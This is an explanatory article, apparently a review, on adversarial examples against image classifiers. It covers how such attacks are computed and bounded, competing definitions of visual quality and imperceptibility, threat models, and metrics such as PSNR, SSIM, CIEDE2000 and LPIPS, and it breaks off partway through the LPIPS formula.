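# The visual quality of adversarial examples and its effect on recognition

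## What adversarial examples are and what "visual quality" means for them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a computer program misidentifies it, while a person should still recognize what it originally showed. These programs are mostly image classifiers, usually neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. A classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence score. An attack depends on the program's label differing from what a person sees, so anyone assessing it needs to know both the label and how the altered image looks. Researchers call the second of these visual quality, imperceptibility or naturalness, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

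Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) show a typical case in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. A classifier labels a photograph of a polar bear "ice bear" with 85.8% confidence. It labels a second picture, which looks the same, "dishwasher" with 100% confidence. The first picture is the source image and the second is the adversarial example. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between them.

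Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks, and coined the term, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one of their figures, a network labels every altered picture "ostrich". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces similar attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

### How a small change produces a wrong label

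The perturbation is not random noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe for computing one, the fast gradient sign method. To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, and a network in training has a loss $J$, a number that grows as its answers get worse. For every number in the source image $x$, the attacker works out whether raising it would raise or lower the loss (this is the gradient), and then moves it by a fixed small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes the loss larger:

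$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. In their demonstration, an $\epsilon$ of .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the output of the classifier GoogLeNet. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) includes a picture of a panda that was altered by this method and classified as a "gibbon".

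Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can be enough using a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. If every number moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is how many numbers the image contains. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Fezza and colleagues used in their experiments, contains 268,203 numbers. With $\epsilon$ at .007, the total therefore rises by nearly 1,900 times the average size of a weight. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

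Random noise does not accumulate like this, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on handwritten digits. Networks still correctly classified 51% of the digits when random noise made them hardly readable, while perturbations with about a sixteenth of that noise's spread reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were computed for.

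### Budgets, access and success

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation an attack may use, under a stated measure of size. The measure here is the largest change to any single number in the image; other attacks count the changed pixels or take the ordinary geometric distance between the two images. Some attacks work within a fixed budget, while others, including the original one by Szegedy and colleagues, search for the smallest perturbation that yields the wrong label. Both kinds involve a trade-off. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack toolkit, a larger $\epsilon$ makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect. Fezza and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method at values from 0.002 to 0.4 to produce images with damage ranging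 from invisible to severe.

Attacks also differ in their goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance, so an attack on the bear aimed at "dishwasher" fails if the classifier outputs "teapot". An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. NIST separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model's design and parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit images and read the model's outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The fast gradient sign method is a white-box attack because computing the gradient directly requires the parameters. A black-box attacker has to find an error by querying the model repeatedly, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

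A black-box attacker can also avoid most of the querying by training a substitute classifier, using full access to it to make adversarial examples, and submitting those to the real target. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The reliability of transfer varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered to defeat one simple classifier on five others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair.

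Attacks are usually summarized by their success rate, the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. This figure means little without knowing which images were counted. If a classifier already mistakes an unaltered photograph of a bear for a dog, an attack can leave the photograph unchanged and still count as a success. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by attacking only photographs that its classifier got right and that show exactly one object from the classifier's list of labels. It used 2,966 such photographs from ImageNet, a public collection used in much of this research. Six attacks, each tried on all of these photographs, had success rates between 8.1% and 92.2%.

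### Restricted and unrestricted attacks

The fast gradient sign method is a restricted attack, meaning that it keeps the perturbation within a bound on pixel differences. The bound is a proxy for appearance, on the assumption that if no pixel changes much, the picture will look the same and still show the same thing. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes this as the widely accepted view. It says many researchers moved away from it because small perturbations became less reliable at fooling classifiers as defences improved, particularly where the attack had to transfer.

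An unrestricted attack has no bound on pixel differences, so it can change many pixels by a large amount, provided the result still looks acceptable in some other sense. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) sorts these attacks by whether they alter the shape of things in the picture, their texture, their colour, or the internal code from which an image generator produces a picture. One of the earliest colour attacks, which Fazlija and colleagues include in their six, shifts the hue and saturation of the image and leaves the brightness alone. The newest attacks translate the photograph into the code of a diffusion model (a kind of image generator), adjust the code until the classifier makes a mistake, and turn the result back into a picture. Several of them limit changes to the code, but Fazlija and colleagues still count them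 as unrestricted, which is reasonable because a small change in the code can mean a large change in the pixels.

The word "unrestricted" covers two different sets of rules. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any picture, with no source image required. Human judges must unanimously agree that the picture is unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle, and the model must confidently give the other answer. The picture doesn't have to look unmodified, so one with crude paint marks could win. Under the definition used by Fazlija and colleagues, people must give the altered image the same label as the source, and the classifier must give a different one. People must also rate the altered image about as free of modification as genuine photographs from the same collection, so crude paint marks could disqualify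 it.

### Three meanings of visual quality

The disagreement over paint marks is part of a wider confusion about visual quality. Researchers who say that an adversarial example has good visual quality may mean any of three things. Fidelity means that a viewer who sees the example next to its source image can't spot a difference. Realism means that the example, seen alone, passes for an unmodified image. Label preservation means that people would still give it the label they gave the source. The polar bear image gets the same answer on all three, which is perhaps why the field took a while to separate them, but the answers can easily differ for other images.

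An adversarial image can look realistic without being faithful to the original. Fazlija and colleagues point out that a background wall looks natural in many colours, whereas a face or the sky does not. If an attack turned the grey wall behind the bear pale green, anyone comparing the two photographs would notice at once, but someone who saw only the green version would have no reason to suspect anything. Recolouring attacks rely on this reasoning, but in practice their images have looked less natural than it suggests. When Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), the average ratings for three recolouring attacks fell between −1.06 and −1.69. Their classifier had been hardened against small perturbations, which may have forced the attacks to recolour images more heavily than usual.

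An adversarial image can have fidelity without realism if its source image already looks odd. Many ImageNet photographs are old, low in resolution and unevenly lit, with artefacts that a present-day viewer may find suspicious. An invisible perturbation added to such a photograph leaves fidelity almost perfect, but a viewer may still judge the result to be doctored, as they might have judged the original. Fazlija and colleagues therefore compare the average rating of altered images with that of unaltered ones from the same collection, allowing a gap of at most 0.2 points, instead of asking whether altered images look real in absolute terms. They call this property imperceptibility, but most of the literature on restricted attacks uses that word for fidelity, so two papers that both claim "imperceptible" changes may rely on quite different evidence.

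An image can also keep its label even though the alteration is plain to see, with or without the original for comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues produced such images by attacking handwritten digits with an $\epsilon$ of .25, which changes every pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, but people can read them without difficulty.

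The opposite failure causes more trouble when counting successful attacks. Fazlija and colleagues found that one diffusion-based attack produced what were in effect new images that only vaguely resembled their sources. If such an attack redraws the polar bear as a realistic white dog and the classifier outputs "dog", the classifier is correct, but a script that compares the output with the source's label, "ice bear", will record a success. Requiring label preservation rules out such cases. Under the definition in *SCOOTER*, the classifier's output has to differ from the label that people give to the altered image.

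The three properties are not fully independent. People who cannot tell two images apart will usually give both the same label, so very high fidelity normally preserves the label. Label preservation does not imply high fidelity, as the digits show. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) similarly distinguishes attackers who must make an undetectable change to a given image, attackers who may change it freely as long as its content survives, and attackers who may submit anything that looks like a real input. The condition on content can be stricter than label preservation. A photograph of a particular person must clearly remain a photograph of that person, even if the label is only "person" and a photograph of anyone would preserve it. In face recognition, where the label is the identity, the two conditions are nearly the same.

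An older sense of "quality", from image processing, is distinct from all of these. Fezza and colleagues note that in that field, a quality metric predicts how good an image looks to people, while a fidelity metric measures how visibly it differs from a reference. A sharpened and brightened copy of a dull photograph might please viewers more than the original does, but it would have lower fidelity.

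### What the automatic scores compare

Asking people to judge images is slow and expensive, so most papers report computed scores, which come from three types of metric that differ in their inputs. A full-reference metric compares the altered image with its source, which makes it a natural candidate for measuring fidelity. A no-reference metric uses only the altered image and so comes closer to measuring realism, although a genuine photograph that is blurred can score badly. A distribution-level metric compares a set of altered images with a set of real ones, so its score describes the set rather than any single image. None of these metrics measures which label a person would give an image, so a good score is possible on any of them even if a bear now looks like a dog.

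## Deciding what visual standard an attack has to meet

Choosing among these metrics requires first deciding what people must still see in the altered image, or must fail to notice. Without such a requirement, it is easy to change a classifier's output. An attacker who wants the polar bear photograph to stop producing "ice bear" can replace it with a photograph of a dishwasher or paint it entirely black. Neither change reveals a fault, because the classifier labels the dishwasher correctly and the black image has no correct label.

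In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat limits on the attacker as part of any claim that a classifier is secure. An attacker without limits could also change the network's stored parameters, which has nothing to do with how well it recognises images. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argue, the claim is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute. For images, the visual standard is the part of the threat model that limits how the attacker may change the picture.

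### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most researchers write that limit as a distance. The attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that lies closest to the source $x$ and still gets the wrong label:

$$\min_{x'} D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = t, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's label, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $D$ measures how far apart two images are. The last condition keeps all $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image. For an untargeted attack, $f(x')$ only has to differ from the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way with ordinary geometric distance as $D$, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) extended it to three distances.

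The label gives the attacker nothing to follow downhill, because it stays constant and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues got around this by dropping the condition on the label and minimising a sum instead:

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x + r,\, t)$$

The perturbation is $r$, the loss is small when the classifier favours the target label $t$, and $c$ sets how heavily the size of $r$ is penalised. The attack searches for a value of $c$ at which the classifier labels the changed image $t$. With a neural network, this finds a small perturbation but not necessarily the smallest one, so its size is an upper bound on the true minimum.

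The other common version fixes the budget in advance and makes the loss as large as possible within it:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the results of this version "constrained" perturbations and those of the minimising version "optimized" ones. A fixed budget gives an error rate at a stated $\epsilon$, while the search for a minimum gives a typical distance at which the classifier fails.

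In both formulas, only $D$ can account for what a person might notice or object to. It is usually one of the three simple measures of a budget: the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the geometric distance ($L_2$) or the largest single change ($L_\infty$). These measures belong to a family called $\ell_p$ norms, which is why papers refer to "$\ell_p$-bounded" attacks.

These distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, one attack might shift every colour value by 4/255, about 1.6% of the full range, while another turns 22 black pixels white. Both results are at an $L_2$ distance of 8.12 from the source. The white pixels are about 64 times the larger change under $L_\infty$, but the faint shift is about 4,000 times larger under $L_0$ because it changes all 89,401 pixels. If both attacks fool the classifier, only the faint shift counts as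 a success under a rule that caps $L_\infty$ at 4/255, and only the white pixels count under a rule that allows 22 changed pixels.

Some changes that hardly matter to a viewer break all three rules. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which is subtle but, for most images, produces a large distance from the original under any norm. They add that a hurried viewer may see no difference between two images that look obviously different to someone with time and a reason to look, so no fixed $\epsilon$ can stand for "invisible" in general.

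One response is to drop the distance and ask directly whether the correct label has changed. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, an opinion piece, proposes this. He writes $g(x)$ for the correct label of an image, as experts would determine it, and counts $x'$ as adversarial when

$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq g(x)$$

assuming that the classifier got the source right. This admits rotated, blurred and visibly altered images as long as the correct answer stays the same. He separates it from a looser definition, $f(x') \neq g(x')$, which covers every mistake a classifier can make, with or without a source image. The drawback of using $g$ is practical: a program can compute $D$ in an instant, but someone has to ask people for $g$.

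### The definition in SCOOTER

Fazlija and colleagues turn that question into an experiment. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example starts from a source image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. Fazlija and colleagues then allow any transformation that has no $\ell_p$ bound on the pixels, and require the result $x'$ to meet three conditions:

$$\text{Label preservation:} \quad h(x') = h(x)$$

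$$\text{Attack success:} \quad f(x') \neq h(x')$$

$$\text{Imperceptibility:} \quad \left| \mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)] \right| \le \Delta$$

Here $h(x)$ is the label that human annotators most often give to image $x$. $R_H$ is a human rating of how modified an image looks, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\Delta$ is the gap between averages that the researcher will tolerate.

A single correct label is required because some photographs contain several things. If a picture shows a dog next to a bicycle, an attack that changes the classifier's answer from "dog" to "bicycle" has only replaced one correct answer with another. Label preservation rules out the dishwasher example and the bear redrawn as a dog. The attack-success condition prevents a correct answer from being counted as an error because the data file has an outdated label.

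The imperceptibility condition excludes attacks that succeed by visibly damaging the image, such as crude paint marks on a bear that everyone still recognises. The definition compares images with the source collection, so it also works for attacks on cartoons or computer-rendered scenes. It does not cover images that an attacker generates from scratch, because two of the conditions need a source image.

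The viewers in this definition never compare $x'$ with $x$ side by side. It therefore requires realism and label preservation, but not fidelity.

This standard also leaves some room for poor images. An altered image can keep its most common label even when far fewer people recognise it. If 95% of annotators called the source a bear and only 40% say so about the altered version, with the rest scattered over other animals, the label still counts as preserved. When researchers apply the rating condition to a set of images, they compare average ratings, which can hide a few bad images. If one altered image in twenty is obviously fake and scores three points below its source, while the others score the same as theirs, the average drops by only 0.15, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues use. A careful report would give the spread of labels and ratings as well as whether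 the attack met the standard.

### Who looks at the image

A realism test matters to an attacker only if somebody looks at the image and would act on a suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues examined the situations that defence papers cite as motivation and found that they often don't meet this condition. They also looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need a perturbation that nobody could detect, but found no convincing example.

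The standard example is a stop sign that someone has altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. This attacker doesn't need to be subtle. Stickers, scratches or any other defacement will do, and the alterations are easy to see on the signs that researchers have built. Someone willing to leave visible traces could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which is simpler, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier in any light.

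In other situations people do look at the image, but they want something else from it. A pirate who streams a boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the copyrighted original. The audience wants the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a thick border as long as it can follow the fight. The table sorts several of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios by what the inspector knows, and adds the hypothetical inspector for whom fidelity would be essential.

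| Situation | Who inspects the image | Do they have the source image? | Standard required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated video stream that must evade automatic matching | Viewers who want it to get through | No | Content preserved; visible changes are acceptable |
| Abusive picture of a particular person that must pass an upload filter | Other users of the site | Usually not | The same person must be recognisable |
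| Advertisement in a spam image | The recipient | There is none | The message must be readable |
| Banned visitor passing face-recognition cameras | Guards who do not know the banned faces | No | Realism: an ordinary, mostly uncovered face |
| Stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition | Nobody | No | None |
| Altered stop sign | Perhaps passers-by | No, but they know what the sign should look like | None strictly; subtlety delays removal |
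| Inspector who checks each image against an original | The inspector | Yes | Fidelity |

Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may still prefer the less visible of two attacks, because it is easier to deny and may keep working for longer. But an attacker who can't manage the invisible version will use the visible one. Borji similarly argues that a face verification system handling millions of images has no one checking the inputs, since employing a person to do so would defeat the purpose of automating it.

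A small perturbation can even be a disadvantage if someone inspects the image after the attack. Suppose a forger alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount while people still see the original one. Any teller who checks the image will see the original amount and reverse the payment. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that traditional forgery, which also fools the teller, may work better for the criminal.

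They also tested how well a defence against small changes works when the attacker only has to preserve the image's content. They took the leading defence for handwritten digits at the time, built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and altered only background pixels more than two steps from a bright stroke. The digits remained readable, but the defence failed on every one. A cruder attack drew a line at a random angle across the image. It needed no access to the network's parameters or training data, and found an error after a median of six tries. Digits on a plain background are unusually easy to attack because so much of the picture is irrelevant to the label, but the defence still did not protect against changes its designers had not planned for.

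### The case for small bounds

Carlini and colleagues concede that attacks within an $\ell_p$ bound are a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend the bound because its precision lets different laboratories test the same claim. They also consider it almost certain that a classifier that fails under small perturbations will fail under more realistic attacks, although resisting small perturbations does not guarantee resistance to realistic attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, similarly calls resistance to small $\ell_p$ perturbations "necessary but not sufficient".

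Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, go somewhat further and describe it as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. Part of their case is that nobody can write down a formula for "means the same to a person", whereas a distance permits mathematical proof. They call a model $F$ locally robust at an image $x$ if, for every possible $x'$,

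$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \implies F(x') = F(x)$$

For some models, a program can prove that no attack within the bound can change the model's answer on a given image. Testing with known attacks can't prove this, and it can make a defence look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that turned out to be much weaker than reported when other researchers attacked them properly.

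The inference from small perturbations to realistic attacks is strongest when the attacker controls the pixels. Someone who uploads a picture and can change anything except its content can also make very slight changes, so they can attack any model that such changes defeat. The inference is weaker for the stop sign, because someone putting stickers on it can't adjust every pixel that the car's camera will record. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that limiting attacks to small perturbations excludes changes that attackers can make in practice and gives them control over the input that they may lack.

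Many of the defences against small changes that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed also caused models to make more mistakes on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one is misclassified. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part of the paper. He thought security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The paper also reproduces a comparison in which a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if the expected type of attacker would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

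Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the guide by Carlini and colleagues, and the two positions can be reconciled. An attack that succeeds within a small bound is good evidence of a weakness in the classifier, but poor evidence that its images would serve a real attacker better than visibly altered ones. An attack can also do harm when its perturbation is visible. Citing stop signs or spam filters to justify a tiny $\epsilon$ therefore confuses testing a classifier for weaknesses with modelling a real attacker.

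### When a small change alters the right answer

Both uses of the bound depend on the assumption, which Carlini and colleagues state explicitly, that a small change under $D$ does not change the correct label. The assumption can fail when, for example, a few added pixels close the gaps in a handwritten 3 and make it an 8. The usual scoring then counts a classifier as resisting the attack if it wrongly keeps answering "3", and as fooled if it correctly switches to "8".

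Researchers call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change. In Borji's notation, $f(x') = f(x)$ while $g(x') \neq g(x)$. The more familiar adversarial examples, where the answer changes when it should stay the same, are called sensitivity-based.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a way to automatically produce images that stay within a norm bound but change the label a person would give, without reference to any particular model. When people judged the results, the human label had changed in 55% of cases under an $L_0$ bound and 21% under an $L_\infty$ bound. The gap is plausible, since completely changing a few pixels can redraw a stroke, while slightly changing every pixel mostly can't. The rates show that an attack can stay within a bound and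 still change the human label. They don't measure how often an ordinary attack does so by accident, because this attack was trying to change the label.

The same paper explains why testing for only one kind of error is inadequate, using an artificial task in which a model has to say which of two concentric spheres a point is on. If the model's boundary between the spheres is slightly off, it may mistake a patch of the outer sphere for the inner one. An attacker can then move a point along the outer sphere into that patch, which changes the model's answer even though the true class is the same. The attacker can also push a point from the inner sphere out into the patch, which changes the true class without changing the model's answer. The same flaw causes both errors, but a test that perturbs points without changing their true class can find only the first.

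A defence that achieves local robustness makes the model give the same answer to every image within $\epsilon$ of the source. If people would label one of those images differently, a model that labels the source correctly must get that image wrong. A proof of robustness then proves that the model makes this error, and making the model more stable cannot fix it. Resistance to small perturbations is therefore necessary only when $\epsilon$ is too small to change what the picture shows.

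Raising $\epsilon$ until it covers visible attacks doesn't work, because a bound that large can also allow changes to what an image shows. Gilmer and colleagues note that their background attack changed images of digits so much that a bound large enough to cover it would also include images of other digits. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier could label them all correctly. Anyone who relies on a bound needs people to label a sample of the altered images at the largest budget in use, and should score the classifier against those labels instead of the source images' labels.

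## Computing quality scores for an altered image

People have to supply the labels, but a program can score how much an altered image differs from its source or from photographs in general. Papers on attacks often report several such scores, because each misses something a viewer might notice. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nine.

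An example shows how the scores differ. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has three colour values for each of its 50,176 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One attacker raises every number by 8/255, which makes the whole picture slightly brighter. Another raises only the numbers inside a square of 28 by 28 pixels, by 64/255. In this example, no number is high enough for either change to push it above 1.

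### Distances between pixel values

The simplest scores are the three measures of a perturbation budget. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of the image's $n$ numbers, then

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

All three are zero for identical images and grow as the images diverge. For this photograph, the maximum is 150,528 for $L_0$, about 388 for $L_2$ and 1 for $L_\infty$. Many papers compute $L_0$ by counting changed pixels instead of changed numbers, which can make it three times smaller.

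The brighter picture has 50,176 changed pixels and an $L_\infty$ of 0.031. The picture with the square has only 784 changed pixels, but its $L_\infty$ is 0.251, eight times larger. Their $L_2$ distances are the same:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 12.2, \qquad \sqrt{2{,}352} \times \tfrac{64}{255} \approx 12.2$$

The square contains one sixty-fourth of the pixel values, and each is changed eight times as much. Because $L_2$ squares each change, the total $L_2$ distance is the same.

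$L_0$ doesn't depend on the size of each change, and $L_\infty$ doesn't depend on how many numbers changed. $L_2$ depends on both but can't separate them. None of the three depends on where the changes are in the image or what was there before, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the image looks clean. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) complain in *AFLOW* that attacks held to the usual $L_\infty$ limits still leave obvious noise.

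$L_2$ also grows with the size of the image. The same slight brightening of a 299 by 299 picture gives 16.2 instead of 12.2. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, correct for this by dividing each distance by the norm of the source image and averaging over the $m$ attacks that succeed:

$$\mathrm{ALD}_p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\|x'_i - x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

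Because of the division, the same brightening gets a higher score on a darker source. It scores 0.063 if every number in the source is 0.5 and 0.31 if every number is 0.1.

Mean squared error (MSE) removes the dependence on size by averaging the squared changes. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

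MAX is the largest possible pixel value, here 1. Higher PSNR is better, identical images have an infinite PSNR, and halving every pixel change adds about 6 dB. Both altered pictures have an MSE of 0.00098 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. For images of the same size, PSNR and $L_2$ can be calculated from each other, so reporting both adds no information.

A third attacker could add or subtract 8/255 at random for each number. The result has the same $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and PSNR as the uniformly brighter picture, but it is grainy all over, while the brighter picture looks like the original photograph taken with a slightly longer exposure.

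### SSIM and the effect of texture

The structural similarity index (SSIM) can tell these two pictures apart, because it compares patterns within small windows, typically 11 by 11 pixels, at matching positions in both images. For a window in the source and the matching window in the altered image,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m\,m'}{c_1 + m^2 + m'^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}}{c_2 + v + v'}$$

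where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the source window, $m'$ and $v'$ are those of the altered window, and $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The first factor compares luminance, or average brightness. The second is the product of a contrast term and a structure term:

$$\frac{c_2 + 2\sqrt{v\,v'}}{c_2 + v + v'} \times \frac{c_2/2 + \mathrm{cov}}{c_2/2 + \sqrt{v\,v'}}$$

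The contrast term falls when one window varies more than the other, and the structure term falls when they vary in different patterns. The constants keep the fractions stable where the picture is very dark or flat. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the standard choices are $c_1 = 0.01^2 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.03^2 = 0.0009$. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical images and can in principle fall to −1.

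In a window with a mean of 0.5, the uniform brightening gives

$$\frac{2(0.5)(0.5314) + 0.0001}{0.5^2 + 0.5314^2 + 0.0001} \approx 0.998$$

for luminance. Adding the same amount to every number leaves the variance and covariance alone, so the second factor is 1 and SSIM is 0.998.

Random noise has the opposite effect. It hardly moves the mean, but it adds a variance of $(8/255)^2 \approx 0.00098$ to the altered window. The covariance stays close to the source's own variance, because the noise is unrelated to the picture. In a nearly flat window with a variance of 0.001, such as part of a plain wall, the contrast-structure factor is

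$$\frac{2(0.001) + 0.0009}{0.001 + 0.00198 + 0.0009} \approx 0.75$$

In a strongly textured window with a variance of 0.04, such as grass in sunlight, it is

$$\frac{2(0.04) + 0.0009}{0.04 + 0.04098 + 0.0009} \approx 0.99$$

The same noise doubles the existing variation on the wall but adds about 2.5% in the grass. Human vision behaves similarly. A strong pattern makes a weaker one on top of it harder to see, an effect researchers call contrast masking. An attacker can therefore hide noise by moving it from the sky to the grass, which raises SSIM without changing PSNR.

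Guo and colleagues turn contrast masking into a separate score, perturbation sensitivity distance. It divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the surrounding region $R(x_j)$ and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{j} \frac{|\delta_j|}{\mathrm{std}(R(x_j))}$$

Their formula has no magnitude bars around $\delta_j$, but they presumably intend the magnitude, because positive and negative noise would otherwise mostly cancel. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit. The standard deviation is 0.032 for the wall and 0.2 for the grass, so the same noise counts about six times as much on the wall. Where the surrounding pixels are all identical, the formula divides by zero, so a working program has to set a minimum for the standard deviation.

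| Alteration | Pixels changed | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture brighter by 8/255 | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 at a mean of 0.5 |
| Random noise of ±8/255 | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 | 30.1 dB | About 0.75 on the wall, 0.99 in the grass |
| One square brighter by 64/255 | 784 | 12.2 | 0.251 | 30.1 dB | Roughly 0.97 or more |

The last row shows a weakness of averaging. Only 1,444 of the 50,176 windows touch the bright square. Even if all of them scored zero, the average would fall only to 0.97, although a viewer would probably see the square at once. A map of the local scores, or the lowest local score, would reveal the change.

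Many programs compute SSIM on a greyscale copy of the image, which discards colour. SSIM also compares windows at fixed positions, so it penalises an unnoticeable sideways shift, especially in a finely textured picture, as the pixel distances do. A common variant, multi-scale SSIM, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image, in which fine noise averages out. It tends to give much higher scores. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, measured an SSIM of 0.664 and a multi-scale SSIM of 0.888 on the same images from DiffAttack, an attack that edits photographs with a diffusion model.

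### Colour difference

PSNR gives red, green and blue equal weight, but green contributes about ten times as much as blue to how light a colour looks. Raising only the green values by 8/255 is therefore easier to notice than raising only the blue values by the same amount, although the PSNR is the same.

CIEDE2000 is a colour-difference formula designed to match perceived differences more closely. A program first converts each pixel from red, green and blue into a lightness, a chroma (the strength of the colour) and a hue. It then combines the differences $\Delta L'$, $\Delta C'$ and $\Delta H'$:

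$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}}$$

The $S$ terms allow larger differences where the eye is less sensitive, for example between two vivid colours. $R_T$ corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue in the blue region, and the $k$ terms, normally all 1, adjust for viewing conditions. Identical colours score 0 and black against white scores 100, so lower is better.

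On a mid-grey pixel, the colour difference is about 3 for the slight brightening and about 20 for the strong one. Averaged over the whole picture, it is 3 for the brighter photograph and 0.3 for the one with the square. The square is therefore ten times milder by this average, but the two alterations have the same PSNR. This is because PSNR squares the changes before averaging them, which gives a few large ones more weight.

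CIEDE2000 is most useful for measuring recolouring attacks. A change of hue that keeps brightness steady barely affects a greyscale SSIM but clearly raises $\Delta E_{00}$. But the formula treats each pixel in isolation, so it doesn't account for texture. Grey noise of ±8/255 on mid-grey pixels scores about 3 whether the pixels belong to a smooth wall or textured grass.

### Distances between network features

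LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, replaces raw pixels with the internal responses of an image classifier. The program passes both images through a trained network and collects the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of responses to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, weights the differences and squares them:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{\phi}^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat{\phi}^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right)\right\|_2^2$$

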